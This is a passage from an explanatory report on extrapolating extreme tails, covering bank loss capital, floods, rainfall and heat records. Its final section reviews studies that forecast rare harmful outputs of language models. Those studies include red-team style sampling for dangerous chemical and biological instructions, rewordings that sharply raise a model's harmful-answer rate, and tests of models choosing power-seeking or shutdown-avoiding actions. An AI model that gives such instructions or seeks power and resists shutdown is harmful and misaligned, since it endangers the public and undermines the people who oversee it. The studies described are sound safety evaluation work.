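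| 0.0001 | 1,700 | 6,850 |

Under the single-loss approximation, the last row applies to a bank with ten losses a year, so the bank would hold about four times as much capital if it chose the Pareto tail.

The curves barely differ where most of the data are. The lognormal puts 3.6 percent of losses above 37, and the Pareto tail puts 3.2 percent there. In a sample of 1,000, the expected number of losses above 37 is therefore 36 or 32, with a standard deviation of about six. Above 483, the expected number is 1 under the lognormal and 1.9 under the Pareto tail. Even three losses that large would be only 2.7 times as likely under the Pareto tail as under the lognormal.

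Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, explain the resemblance. On logarithmic axes, a Pareto density is a straight line and a lognormal density curves downward. The curve bends less as σ grows. If σ is a few units, it can look straight even when the largest values are thousands of times the smallest.

### Exponential tails and power laws

It can be hard to tell even an exponential tail from a power law. Heyde and Kou (2004), in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, called the distinction "surprisingly difficult" for popular methods and said it takes particularly large samples. Their claim rests on a comparison, summarised by Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013) in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords*, of the Laplace distribution (two exponential distributions back to back) with Student's t for tail indices from 3 to 7.

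When scaled to a variance of 1, the Laplace distribution has a 0.999 quantile of 4.39. The same quantile for Student's t is 5.90 with an index of 3, but only 4.25 with an index of 6 and 4.04 with an index of 7. At this level, the Laplace's exponential tail is heavier than the power-law tails with indices of 6 and 7, which overtake it only further out. So you couldn't tell which tail is eventually heavier even from a perfect estimate of the 0.999 quantile.

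Kou and colleagues report that with 5,000 observations, or about 20 years of daily returns, the 95 percent interval for the Laplace quantile overlaps the intervals for all five versions of Student's t. The large-sample formula implies that the intervals would stop overlapping at about 12,500 observations for an index of 3, 35,000 for an index of 4 and 390,000 for an index of 5. Kou and colleagues conclude that the choice of tail may depend on the modeller's preferences.

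The comparison doesn't justify such a general conclusion. It uses only the empirical 0.999 quantile, which in a sample of 5,000 depends on about five exceedances. Del Castillo, Daoudi and Lockhart (2011) found in *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* that a test using more of the sample can do much better.

Del Castillo and colleagues' test uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For an exponential distribution, the excesses over any threshold have a coefficient of 1. They calculated it for the whole sample, the top half, the top quarter and so on, and combined the departures from 1 into a single statistic. They tried several versions of the test on the absolute values of Student's t. The absolute values of a Laplace distribution are exponential, so this amounts to Heyde and Kou's comparison. With 2,000 observations,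 the version that used three thresholds rejected the exponential in at least 97 percent of samples for every index from 1 to 10.

But some of these rejections had little to do with the tail. Student's t has a rounded peak at zero, where the Laplace has a sharp one. For an index of 10, the absolute values of Student's t have an overall coefficient of variation of about 0.82. That would normally suggest a tail lighter than the exponential, although the true tail is a power law. The test correctly rejects the exponential, but an analyst could easily draw the wrong conclusion about extreme values.

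An exponential tail is easier to rule out when the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a very heavy tail. Del Castillo and colleagues found that with 50 values they could reject the exponential in 78 percent of samples when the tail index was 2, but in only 14 percent when it was 10. Operational losses usually have an index closer to 2, so a bank will find it harder to choose between heavy-tailed distributions than to rule out the exponential.

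### Why ordinary tests of fit miss the tail

Analysts usually check a model with a goodness-of-fit test, which measures how far the data depart from the model. One of the most popular, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of observations below each value with the share the model predicts, and takes the largest gap. If the model was specified in advance, the test rejects it at the 5 percent level when the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 observations.

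If two models agree up to the 99th percentile, their cumulative probabilities can't differ by more than one percentage point beyond it, even if one predicts losses a thousand times as large. The permitted gap shrinks to one point only at about 18,500 observations. For the lognormal and Pareto tails above, the probabilities differ by at most about 0.1 points beyond 105.

The test permits the same gap everywhere, although chance affects the shares much less in the tail. The Anderson–Darling test corrects for this by giving more weight to gaps where chance variation is small. But putting too much weight on the tail weakens a test, because few observations lie there. Lockhart (1991), in *Overweight Tails are Inefficient*, proved that tests which depend almost entirely on a vanishing share of extreme observations have zero efficiency in large samples. Compared with a good test, they need ever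 more data to detect the same small departure.

### The Boston Fed's seven banks

Dutta and Perry (2006), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study *A Tale of Tails*, examined what this meant for capital. They used data from the US regulators' 2004 exercise and kept the seven banks that had reported at least 1,000 losses of $10,000 or more. They fitted each bank's losses with the exponential, gamma, Weibull, lognormal, log-logistic and generalized Pareto distributions, and with two four-parameter families, which are more flexible. They also fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to only the largest 5 or 10 percent of losses, and resampled the recorded losses without any model. For each method, they simulated a million years of losses and took the 0.999 quantile of the yearly total.

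The tests of fit rejected the exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions for nearly all the banks. The heavier-tailed families mostly passed at least one test, but often gave absurd capital estimates. When Dutta and Perry fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest 5 percent of losses, the estimated capital exceeded the bank's total assets at three of the seven banks. The tests didn't help in choosing a threshold either, because the generalized Pareto passed at almost every threshold Dutta and Perry tried, up to 1,000 exceedances.

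The study also uses a version of Weissman's formula for yearly totals, which shows how curves that fit about equally well can give such different figures. It puts capital at approximately

τ × (1000N)^γ

where τ is the threshold and N is the average number of losses above it in a year. If N is 50, raising γ from 0.9 to 1.1 multiplies capital by 8.7. With 100 losses above the threshold, the Hill estimator has a standard deviation of about 0.1 when γ is near 1, so either estimate could easily come from the same bank.

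Dutta and Perry preferred the g-and-h distribution, a four-parameter family that stretches and skews a normal distribution. Its median capital figure was 0.79 percent of a bank's assets, compared with 0.27 percent for drawing from recorded losses. It was the only fitted distribution that gave figures they considered realistic at all seven banks. They judged its fit from graphs and did not apply the formal tests to it. They also preferred models that gave realistic capital figures, which they defined as less than 3 percent of assets, but the sample of losses can't confirm that judgement about how much a bank could plausibly lose.

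A simulation with a known answer shows how such judgements can go wrong. Mitic (2023), in *Reasonableness and Correctness for Operational Value-at-Risk*, drew 500 losses from a lognormal with σ = 2, treated them as five years of records and fitted 14 distributions. Twelve passed a goodness-of-fit test. The true 0.999 quantile of the yearly loss is about $129 million. The fitted lognormal gave $134 million, the g-and-h $8.2 million and the generalized Pareto $23.4 billion. The gamma distribution has a light tail, so its estimate of $3 trillion probably reflects a failed fit.

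The lognormal also had the best fit score, but the mixture of lognormal and gamma distributions tied with it and several others came close. To choose among them, Mitic proposes that capital based on five years of data should be roughly half the total recorded losses. Such a check can exclude a figure in the trillions, but in this example it rejects the lognormal, which is the right answer, as too high. It selects a Weibull distribution with capital of $34.3 million, about a quarter of the true figure.

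### Tests aimed at the tail

An analyst choosing between only two families can use a test designed to separate them. For the Pareto and the lognormal, Malevergne and colleagues use the uniformly most powerful unbiased test. A test is unbiased if it rejects the Pareto no more often than its stated error rate when the data are Pareto, and at least that often when they are lognormal. No other unbiased test detects any lognormal alternative more often than this one.

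The calculation divides each value above a threshold by the threshold, takes the logarithms, and divides their standard deviation by their mean. If the tail is Pareto, the logarithms are exponentially distributed and the ratio should be close to 1. If the tail is lognormal, the logarithms follow the upper end of a normal distribution, which falls off faster, so the ratio is lower. It is 0.87 for the top tenth of a lognormal distribution, 0.92 for the top hundredth and 0.94 for the top thousandth.

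For k values from a Pareto tail, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√k, which makes it possible to calculate the sample size needed. The table assumes a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a Pareto tail and a 90 percent chance of detecting a lognormal one.

| Part of the sample used | Observations needed in that part | Observations needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 350 | 3,500 |
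| Top hundredth | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Top thousandth | 2,000 | 2 million |

These numbers are the same for every σ. A larger σ spreads the top tenth over a wider range, but it raises the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms in the same proportion.

The first row is encouraging for extrapolation. If one of the two families describes the whole top tenth, 3,500 losses are usually enough to tell which, whereas estimating the 0.999 quantile of the lognormal by counting takes 140,986. With 1,000 losses, the test detects the lognormal only about 40 percent of the time. If the analyst trusts the two families only in the top hundredth, telling them apart takes nearly as many losses as counting does.

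Malevergne and colleagues applied the test to a dispute about the sizes of US cities in the 2000 census. Jan Eeckhout had argued that all of them followed a lognormal distribution, and Moshe Levy that the largest 0.6 percent followed a Pareto distribution. Both had used general tests of fit. The more powerful test did not reject a Pareto tail for the thousand or so largest cities, but it did when many smaller ones were included.

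The test's failure to reject the Pareto is evidence for it, though not proof. Even if those thousand cities were only the top hundredth of a lognormal, the test would have rejected the Pareto about nine times in ten. Malevergne and colleagues also estimated the tail index at 1.4, give or take 0.1, which excludes Zipf's law, the popular rule that the index for cities is 1.

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) considers the debate settled in favour of the Pareto for the thousand largest US cities. But when it tested the 35 largest cities in each of 14 countries for outliers, London was the clearest outlier from the Pareto tail. A curve can therefore fit most of the large values but not the largest, which in a bank's records would be the loss that matters most.

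Large samples of financial returns have sometimes been evidence against both simple models. *New statistic for financial return distributions* (2004) examined daily changes in the Dow Jones index over the twentieth century and five-minute changes in the Nasdaq over one year. Most of the returns looked roughly exponential, and the most extreme ones looked closer to a power law. But in data sets of about 20,000 points, the paper still found detectable departures from a pure power law among the largest returns.

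The answer can also depend on which end of the distribution the analyst tests. Del Castillo and colleagues took the 2,000 largest daily rises and 2,000 largest daily falls in the dollar against the yen between 1979 and 2003. Their test rejected an exponential tail for the falls but not for the rises, which surprised them because a fall in the dollar is a rise in the yen. Rejecting the exponential did not settle how heavy the tail was. A generalized Pareto fit to the falls gave a tail index of 13.5, while a fit to the yearly maxima gave 5.5, with an interval so wide that it included both infinite means and finite maximums.

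### Choosing among more than two shapes

*Testing the Pareto law through a Stein-Laplace characterization* (2026) proposes new tests for the Pareto distribution. Others have tried to classify tails without fitting a particular distribution. In *Entropic Plots for Tail Type Classification*, Zhang and Zhang (2022) start from a formula, usually credited to Alan Turing, that estimates the total probability of values that haven't yet appeared. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of values that appeared exactly once. This unseen probability shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the tail. Zhang and Zhang draw one plot for each of three types of tail and choose the type whose plot is closest to a straight line.

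They tested the method on 10,000 simulated samples of each type and size. The table shows how often it chose correctly.

| Observations | Power law | Stretched exponential | Nearly exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 23% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

A stretched exponential tail falls like e^(−λx^c), with c between 0 and 1, so it is lighter than any power law but heavier than an exponential. The third type is lighter than the stretched exponential.

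These results are better than Heyde and Kou's warning might suggest, but every simulated sample came from an exact example of one of the three types, and none came from a lognormal. Real data may also follow one type in the range of the sample and another beyond it. When Zhang and Zhang applied the method to 30,000 one-minute returns on Amazon shares, all three plots looked nearly straight. The third was the straightest for both gains and losses, so they classified both tails as nearly exponential. They recommend the method as a first step in narrowing down the possible models.

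### What a passed test leaves open

No sample is large enough to show which tail is right if the alternatives can resemble each other as closely as we like. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* shows that a stretched exponential can match a Pareto distribution to any desired accuracy over any chosen range if its parameters are free to vary. That range can cover every observation, and the two tails will still eventually diverge beyond it. With more data, an analyst can reject a particular stretched exponential, but another one will match the Pareto over the longer range.

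A model can pass a test and still give large errors. Suppose the thousand largest of a bank's 10,000 losses pass the test for a Pareto tail, and the Hill estimate of γ is 0.5. The true tail could still bend away from a power law as much as a lognormal does above its one-in-100 value, because the test misses a bend of that size about one time in ten. Weissman's formula would then typically be 28 percent too high for the one-in-a-thousand loss and 2.8 times too high for the one-in-100,000 loss. The error formula for an exact power law gives errors of only 15 and 29 percent for these losses. A gentler bend would cause a smaller error, but the test would miss it more often.

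## Whether extrapolations have held up when checked

The only direct check on an extrapolation is to compare its predictions with new observations. For a one-in-a-thousand quantile, that comparison takes more observations than most banks or flood agencies will ever collect.

### How many new observations a check needs

Suppose a bank states that its yearly loss exceeds €100 million with probability 0.001, but the true probability is 0.002. A supervisor who wants a 90 percent chance of detecting this error, and at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting a correct claim, needs about 13,000 new yearly totals. If the bank's claim were correct, an average of 13 of those totals would exceed €100 million, and the supervisor would reject the claim if 20 or more did. If the true probability were 0.0005, so that the bank was holding too much capital, detecting the error with the same two requirements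 would take about 27,000 years.

Larger errors are easier to detect. If the true probability is 0.01, ten times what the bank stated, about 530 yearly totals are enough, though that is still far more than any bank has. Three exceedances among them would justify rejecting the bank's claim.

A few surprising years at a single site are weak evidence that an estimate is wrong. The Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group's *Bulletin 17-B Guidelines for Determining Flood Frequency Frequently Asked Questions* explains that two exceedances of an estimated hundred-year flood within ten years can be due to chance. The probability is about 0.4 percent at any one river, but across the 7,500 gauges in the USGS network, chance alone would produce this at about 32 rivers a decade.

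Researchers can make up for the shortage by pooling many series. Those 7,500 gauges produce 13,000 yearly peaks in less than two years. But a pooled test shows only whether the estimates are right on average, since estimates that are too high at some rivers can offset those that are too low at others. Neighbouring rivers also flood together. Benson (1962), in *Evolution of Methods for Evaluating the Occurrence of Floods*, analysed 164 gauging stations in New England and found that five or six major storms had caused the three or four highest peaks at most of them. The typical correlation between the yearly peaks at two stations was only 0.26, yet Benson calculated that for estimating an average peak, the 164 stations gave only about as much information as three independent ones.

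Adding stations in the same region wouldn't help much. If every pair has correlation ρ, n stations are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.8 here. A useful pooled test therefore has to cover regions far enough apart to have different storms.

The alternative is to work where new observations are cheap, as they are in simulations and in some tests of software.

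### Benson's thousand-year river

In 1952 Benson, a USGS engineer, tested flood estimates on an imaginary river whose flood distribution was known. Dalrymple (1960) later published the study in *Flood-frequency analyses, Manual of Hydrology*. Benson started with 1,000 yearly peaks that exactly followed a Gumbel distribution (the generalized extreme value distribution with γ = 0), which forms a straight line on graph paper designed for the purpose. Benson then drew peaks at random to make records of 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, plotted a frequency curve for each, and extended the curves beyond the records to see how far they strayed from the known line.

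Even the curves from 100-year records varied more than expected. Estimates of the mean annual flood, which a river exceeds about once in 2.33 years, required 12 years of records to fall within 25 percent of the true value 95 percent of the time. Textbooks still reproduce Benson's figures for rarer floods, which include 48 years of records to estimate the hundred-year flood with the same accuracy and 115 years to estimate it within 10 percent.

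These figures are low because Benson's river really did follow the straight line. His experiment therefore measured only the error due to chance. The 12-year figure implies that the standard deviation of the yearly peaks was about 43 percent of their mean. For a Gumbel distribution with that spread, large-sample theory implies that a maximum-likelihood fit needs about 134 years of record to estimate the hundred-year flood with a 10 percent error, and about 156 years for the thousand-year flood. The thousand-year flood requires only 22 more years because the analyst already knows the shape of the curve.

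Real records gave less reason for confidence in the shape of the distribution. Benson's 1962 report describes plotting about 100 of the longest flood records in the United States on several types of graph paper, each of which would turn one theoretical distribution into a straight line. No type consistently produced straight lines. Some departures looked random, but others followed a geographical pattern, with curves that tended to bend upwards in some regions and downwards in others. Short records could explain random departures, but a regional pattern suggests that a single family of curves would be too low in some places and too high in others. Benson also noted that published reports had estimated floods as rare as one in 10,000 years from less than 50 years of data.

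US federal agencies nevertheless wanted a uniform method. *Uniform Flood-Frequency Estimating Methods for Federal Agencies* (Benson, 1968) describes how a working group compared six methods at ten sites with long records. The agencies chose the log-Pearson type III distribution, a three-parameter family for the logarithm of the flow. With ten records of that era, the group could see how the methods differed but couldn't tell which one estimated the thousand-year flood correctly.

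Estimates from the chosen method still depend heavily on which years it uses. *Effect of Period of Record on Flood Prediction* reports that predictions from different ten-year periods varied by as much as 59 percent, and warns that the precision of the calculated answer inspires unwarranted confidence. USGS's *Importance of record length with respect to estimating the 1-percent chance flood* (2010) describes a river in Georgia where the estimated hundred-year flood changed substantially with the length of the record. A later simulation, *Record Length Requirements for Annual Maximum Flood Series*, measured the error in estimating the 2-, 10- and 100-year floods with a fitted log-Pearson type III distribution. The error was larger for rarer floods and for more skewed distributions.

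### The Venezuelan rainfall of December 1999

In December 1999, more than 410 millimetres of rain fell in a day at a station on the central coast of Venezuela, almost three times the station's previous record. The floods and landslides killed up to 30,000 people by some estimates. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, asked what an analyst could have predicted from the earlier data, which included about fifty yearly maxima.

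A Gumbel distribution fitted to those maxima gave the event a return period of about 17.6 million years. A generalized extreme value distribution, with γ also estimated from the data, gave about 4,280 years.

The two answers differ so much because of a small change in γ. In the Gumbel fit, a return period of 17.6 million years puts the rainfall about 16.7 scale units above the location parameter, so its yearly probability is roughly e^(−16.7). Keeping the location and scale the same but raising γ to 0.15 changes the probability to

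(1 + 0.15 × 16.7)^(−1/0.15)

or about 1 in 4,300. With γ = 0.25 it would be about 1 in 700. An estimate of γ from fifty yearly maxima has a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, so the earlier record was consistent with any of these values. By choosing the Gumbel, an analyst would have assumed that γ was exactly zero, and the error bars would not have included the uncertainty about it.

In a companion paper, *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* (2003), Coles, Pericchi and Sisson averaged over the uncertain parameters, which reduced the estimated return period to hundreds of years. They also modelled daily rainfall with separate seasons and concluded that the event had been extreme but not implausible. Their analysis used only information available before the disaster, but they chose the models afterwards, knowing what had happened, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast.

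Statisticians also noticed the case because something extraordinary had happened there. Suppose the world had 10,000 independent rain gauges with 50 years of records each, or 500,000 station-years. If the Gumbel estimate were right and typical of the other stations, the chance of even one event this rare in all those records would be under 3 percent. With the 4,280-year return period from the more flexible curve, about 117 such events would be expected. The disaster is therefore strong evidence against the Gumbel fit, even after allowing for how the case was selected, but only weak evidence against the more flexible curve.

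### The heatwave of June 2021

In June 2021, the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, breaking Canada's previous record of 45.0 °C. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast of the US and Canada in June 2021*, fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to the region's hottest day of each year since 1950, letting the location parameter rise with global temperature. When they used only the years before 2021, the heatwave exceeded the fitted distribution's upper limit, so the model gave it a probability of zero.

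Yearly maximum temperatures usually give a negative γ, and the distribution then has a finite upper limit at

μ + σ/|γ|

This limit is very sensitive to γ. If the scale σ is 2 °C, the limit is above the location parameter μ by 6.7 °C for γ = −0.3, 10 °C for γ = −0.2 and 20 °C for γ = −0.1. Estimates of γ from seventy yearly maxima are commonly off by 0.1, so the fitted limit was a poor estimate of the highest temperature physically possible.

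Zeder, Sippel and colleagues (2023) measured how short records affect estimates of extreme heat in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics of Temperature Extremes*. They used climate simulations covering many more years than the real record, and artificial data from known extreme value distributions. Fits to short records generally underestimated the most extreme temperatures, which made rare heatwaves look rarer than they were. This bias had grown in recent decades as the warming signal became stronger. Letting the distribution shift with global temperature is therefore necessary, but it doesn't remove the bias.

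Philip and colleagues estimated that a heatwave this rare would have been about 2 degrees cooler before industrialisation. That is less than half the margin by which Lytton broke the national record, and the model already included a warming trend, so warming of that size doesn't explain why the temperatures exceeded the fitted limit. The short record is part of the explanation, and an unusual combination of weather conditions may be another.

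When Philip and colleagues included the 2021 heatwave in the data, they estimated a return period of roughly 1,000 years in the current climate, with a wide margin of error. But Zeder and colleagues point out that an analysis prompted by an extreme event is biased by its timing, and that the result depends on whether the analyst includes the event. The estimate made without the heatwave implied that it was impossible, so the 1,000-year figure depends on a single observation.

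The extrapolations for the Venezuelan rainfall and the heatwave erred in the same direction, but we can't tell from these two cases how often extrapolations fail. Measuring the failure rate requires making many forecasts in advance and counting both the successes and the failures.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Researchers can run such a test on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they can generate new observations quickly. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, and a query that has produced a thousand harmless answers can still produce a harmful one. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a company whose model answers billions of queries needs to know about the largest ones.

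Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to forecast the worst of many future queries from a much smaller sample. They first converted each query's probability p of a harmful answer into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise bunch up near zero. Jones and colleagues assumed that the scores have an exponential tail, the γ = 0 case of extreme value theory. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should then fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

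This means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the worst query's chance of producing a harmful answer. Suppose that chance is typically 1 in 100 million (10^(−8)) for the worst of 100 queries and 1 in a million (10^(−6)) for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the chance should be 10^(−4.5), or about 1 in 32,000, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 2,400 for the worst of 100,000.

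For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to −ln p using the whole sample, which amounts to fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. This models the whole distribution, whereas the extrapolation uses only the tail, although the lognormal was a simple baseline not tailored to these data.

The main test concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this can be calculated without generating thousands of answers. They then used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested four of Anthropic's Claude models, all of which the company has since superseded.

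In a second set of tests, the models answered multiple-choice questions by choosing between two actions, one of which involved something like seeking power or avoiding shutdown. These tests varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The table shows the average error of the forecasts in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

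| Forecast | Tail fit | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 100 queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of choosing the bad action | 0.06 | 0.12 |
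| Share of system prompts that lead to the bad action | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail fit did better in every row, but an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the lognormal. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the tail forecasts for the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000.

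The tail fit underestimated the highest probability in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the lognormal, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they could lead a company to release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

The errors of the tail fit and the lognormal also had different causes. When Jones and colleagues averaged each method's forecasts of how common dangerous queries were across many samples of the same size, the tail fit's error fell by half, but the lognormal's hardly changed. Averaging reduces sampling error, so much of the tail fit's error must have come from sampling, as expected from a line fitted to ten points. Most of the lognormal's error must have come from assuming the wrong shape for the distribution.

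Jones and colleagues also got good results in a smaller but more realistic test, where they estimated each query's probability by generating answers and checking for a keyword specific to the substance. The average error for the highest probability was 0.17 powers of ten. The test covered 10,000 queries and included only substances for which no query in a sample of 100 had a probability of 0.5 or more.

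They then used the forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should send the target model many queries from a cheap query-writing model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right about which option would find the more dangerous query 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time. The gain was modest and came mostly in cases where the choice mattered.

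### Measuring the probabilities directly

The probability of one particular harmful sentence is only a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with fewer answers than ordinary sampling needs. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, generated answers from the altered model, and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weights correct for the alteration, so the weighted share of harmful answers estimates the original model's rate. With 500 answers, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers.

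Angell and colleagues checked the method by generating 10,000 ordinary answers to each query. Its estimates mostly agreed with this benchmark, which was itself uncertain for the rarest answers. For example, ten harmful answers out of 10,000 give an estimated probability of 0.001, with an exact 95 percent interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

The repeated sampling also revealed harmful answers that a single test of each request can miss. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

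Angell and colleagues then tested whether these estimates could predict the risk from unseen queries. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, which gave 7,725 queries, and assigned 30 percent of them at random to an evaluation set. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is no higher than τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

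1 − F(τ)^n

Estimating F from the evaluation set gave reliable predictions for the other 70 percent.

This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set. The unseen set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, so the predictions hardly had to extrapolate. The random split also put rewordings of the same request in both sets. The chance that all 25 versions of a given request fell in the unseen set is about 1 in 7,500, so the evaluation set almost certainly contained some version of every request. The result shows that risk estimates carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether they carry over to new kinds of request.

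### Longer forecasts and changed conditions

In all the language-model tests, the queries to be forecast came from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues stated this assumption and did not study what happens when the source changes. They acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to its answers, and that users may find new uses for it. Conditions change for rivers and banks too, but people looking for a model's weak points are likely to change the distribution of queries much faster.

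In experiments by Angell and colleagues, rewording a request could by itself greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, that probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent in the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, none of which was a deliberate attempt to get around the model's safeguards. Evaluators could not have detected this with a set that contained only the original wording.

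Engelke and colleagues cite studies in which AI weather models, which learn from past weather, did worse than physical models on record-breaking events. The AI models did not use extreme value theory to extrapolate, so the results are not direct evidence against it. But they suggest that knowledge of the physics can help beyond the range of past data, as Klemeš argued about rivers.

The tests also extrapolated over much shorter distances than some users need. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled, partly because they had to generate the queries they were forecasting. They suggest that going to billions of queries would require "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. In the example where the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase, extending the line gives the worst of a billion queries about an 8.5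 percent chance of producing a harmful answer.

However, the uncertainty grows quickly with the length of the extrapolation. With ten scores, the slope of the line has a relative standard deviation of at least about 32 percent. An error of one standard deviation in either direction moves the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries to about 1 in 27,000 or 1 in 370. For the worst of a billion, the forecast ranges from about 1 percent to 27 percent, even if the line is perfectly straight. Jones and colleagues also noticed that their forecasts in the budget experiment tended to be slightly too high, and that the excess grew with the length of the forecast. This suggests the true line bends a little, and a bend too small to matter over two or three powers of ten could matter over six.

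They propose repeating the forecasts while a model is in use. Each day's queries would enlarge the sample, reduce how far the forecast has to extrapolate, and reveal some changes in how people use the model. A company with millions of users could update its estimate every day, whereas a hydrologist gets one new peak a year from each river.
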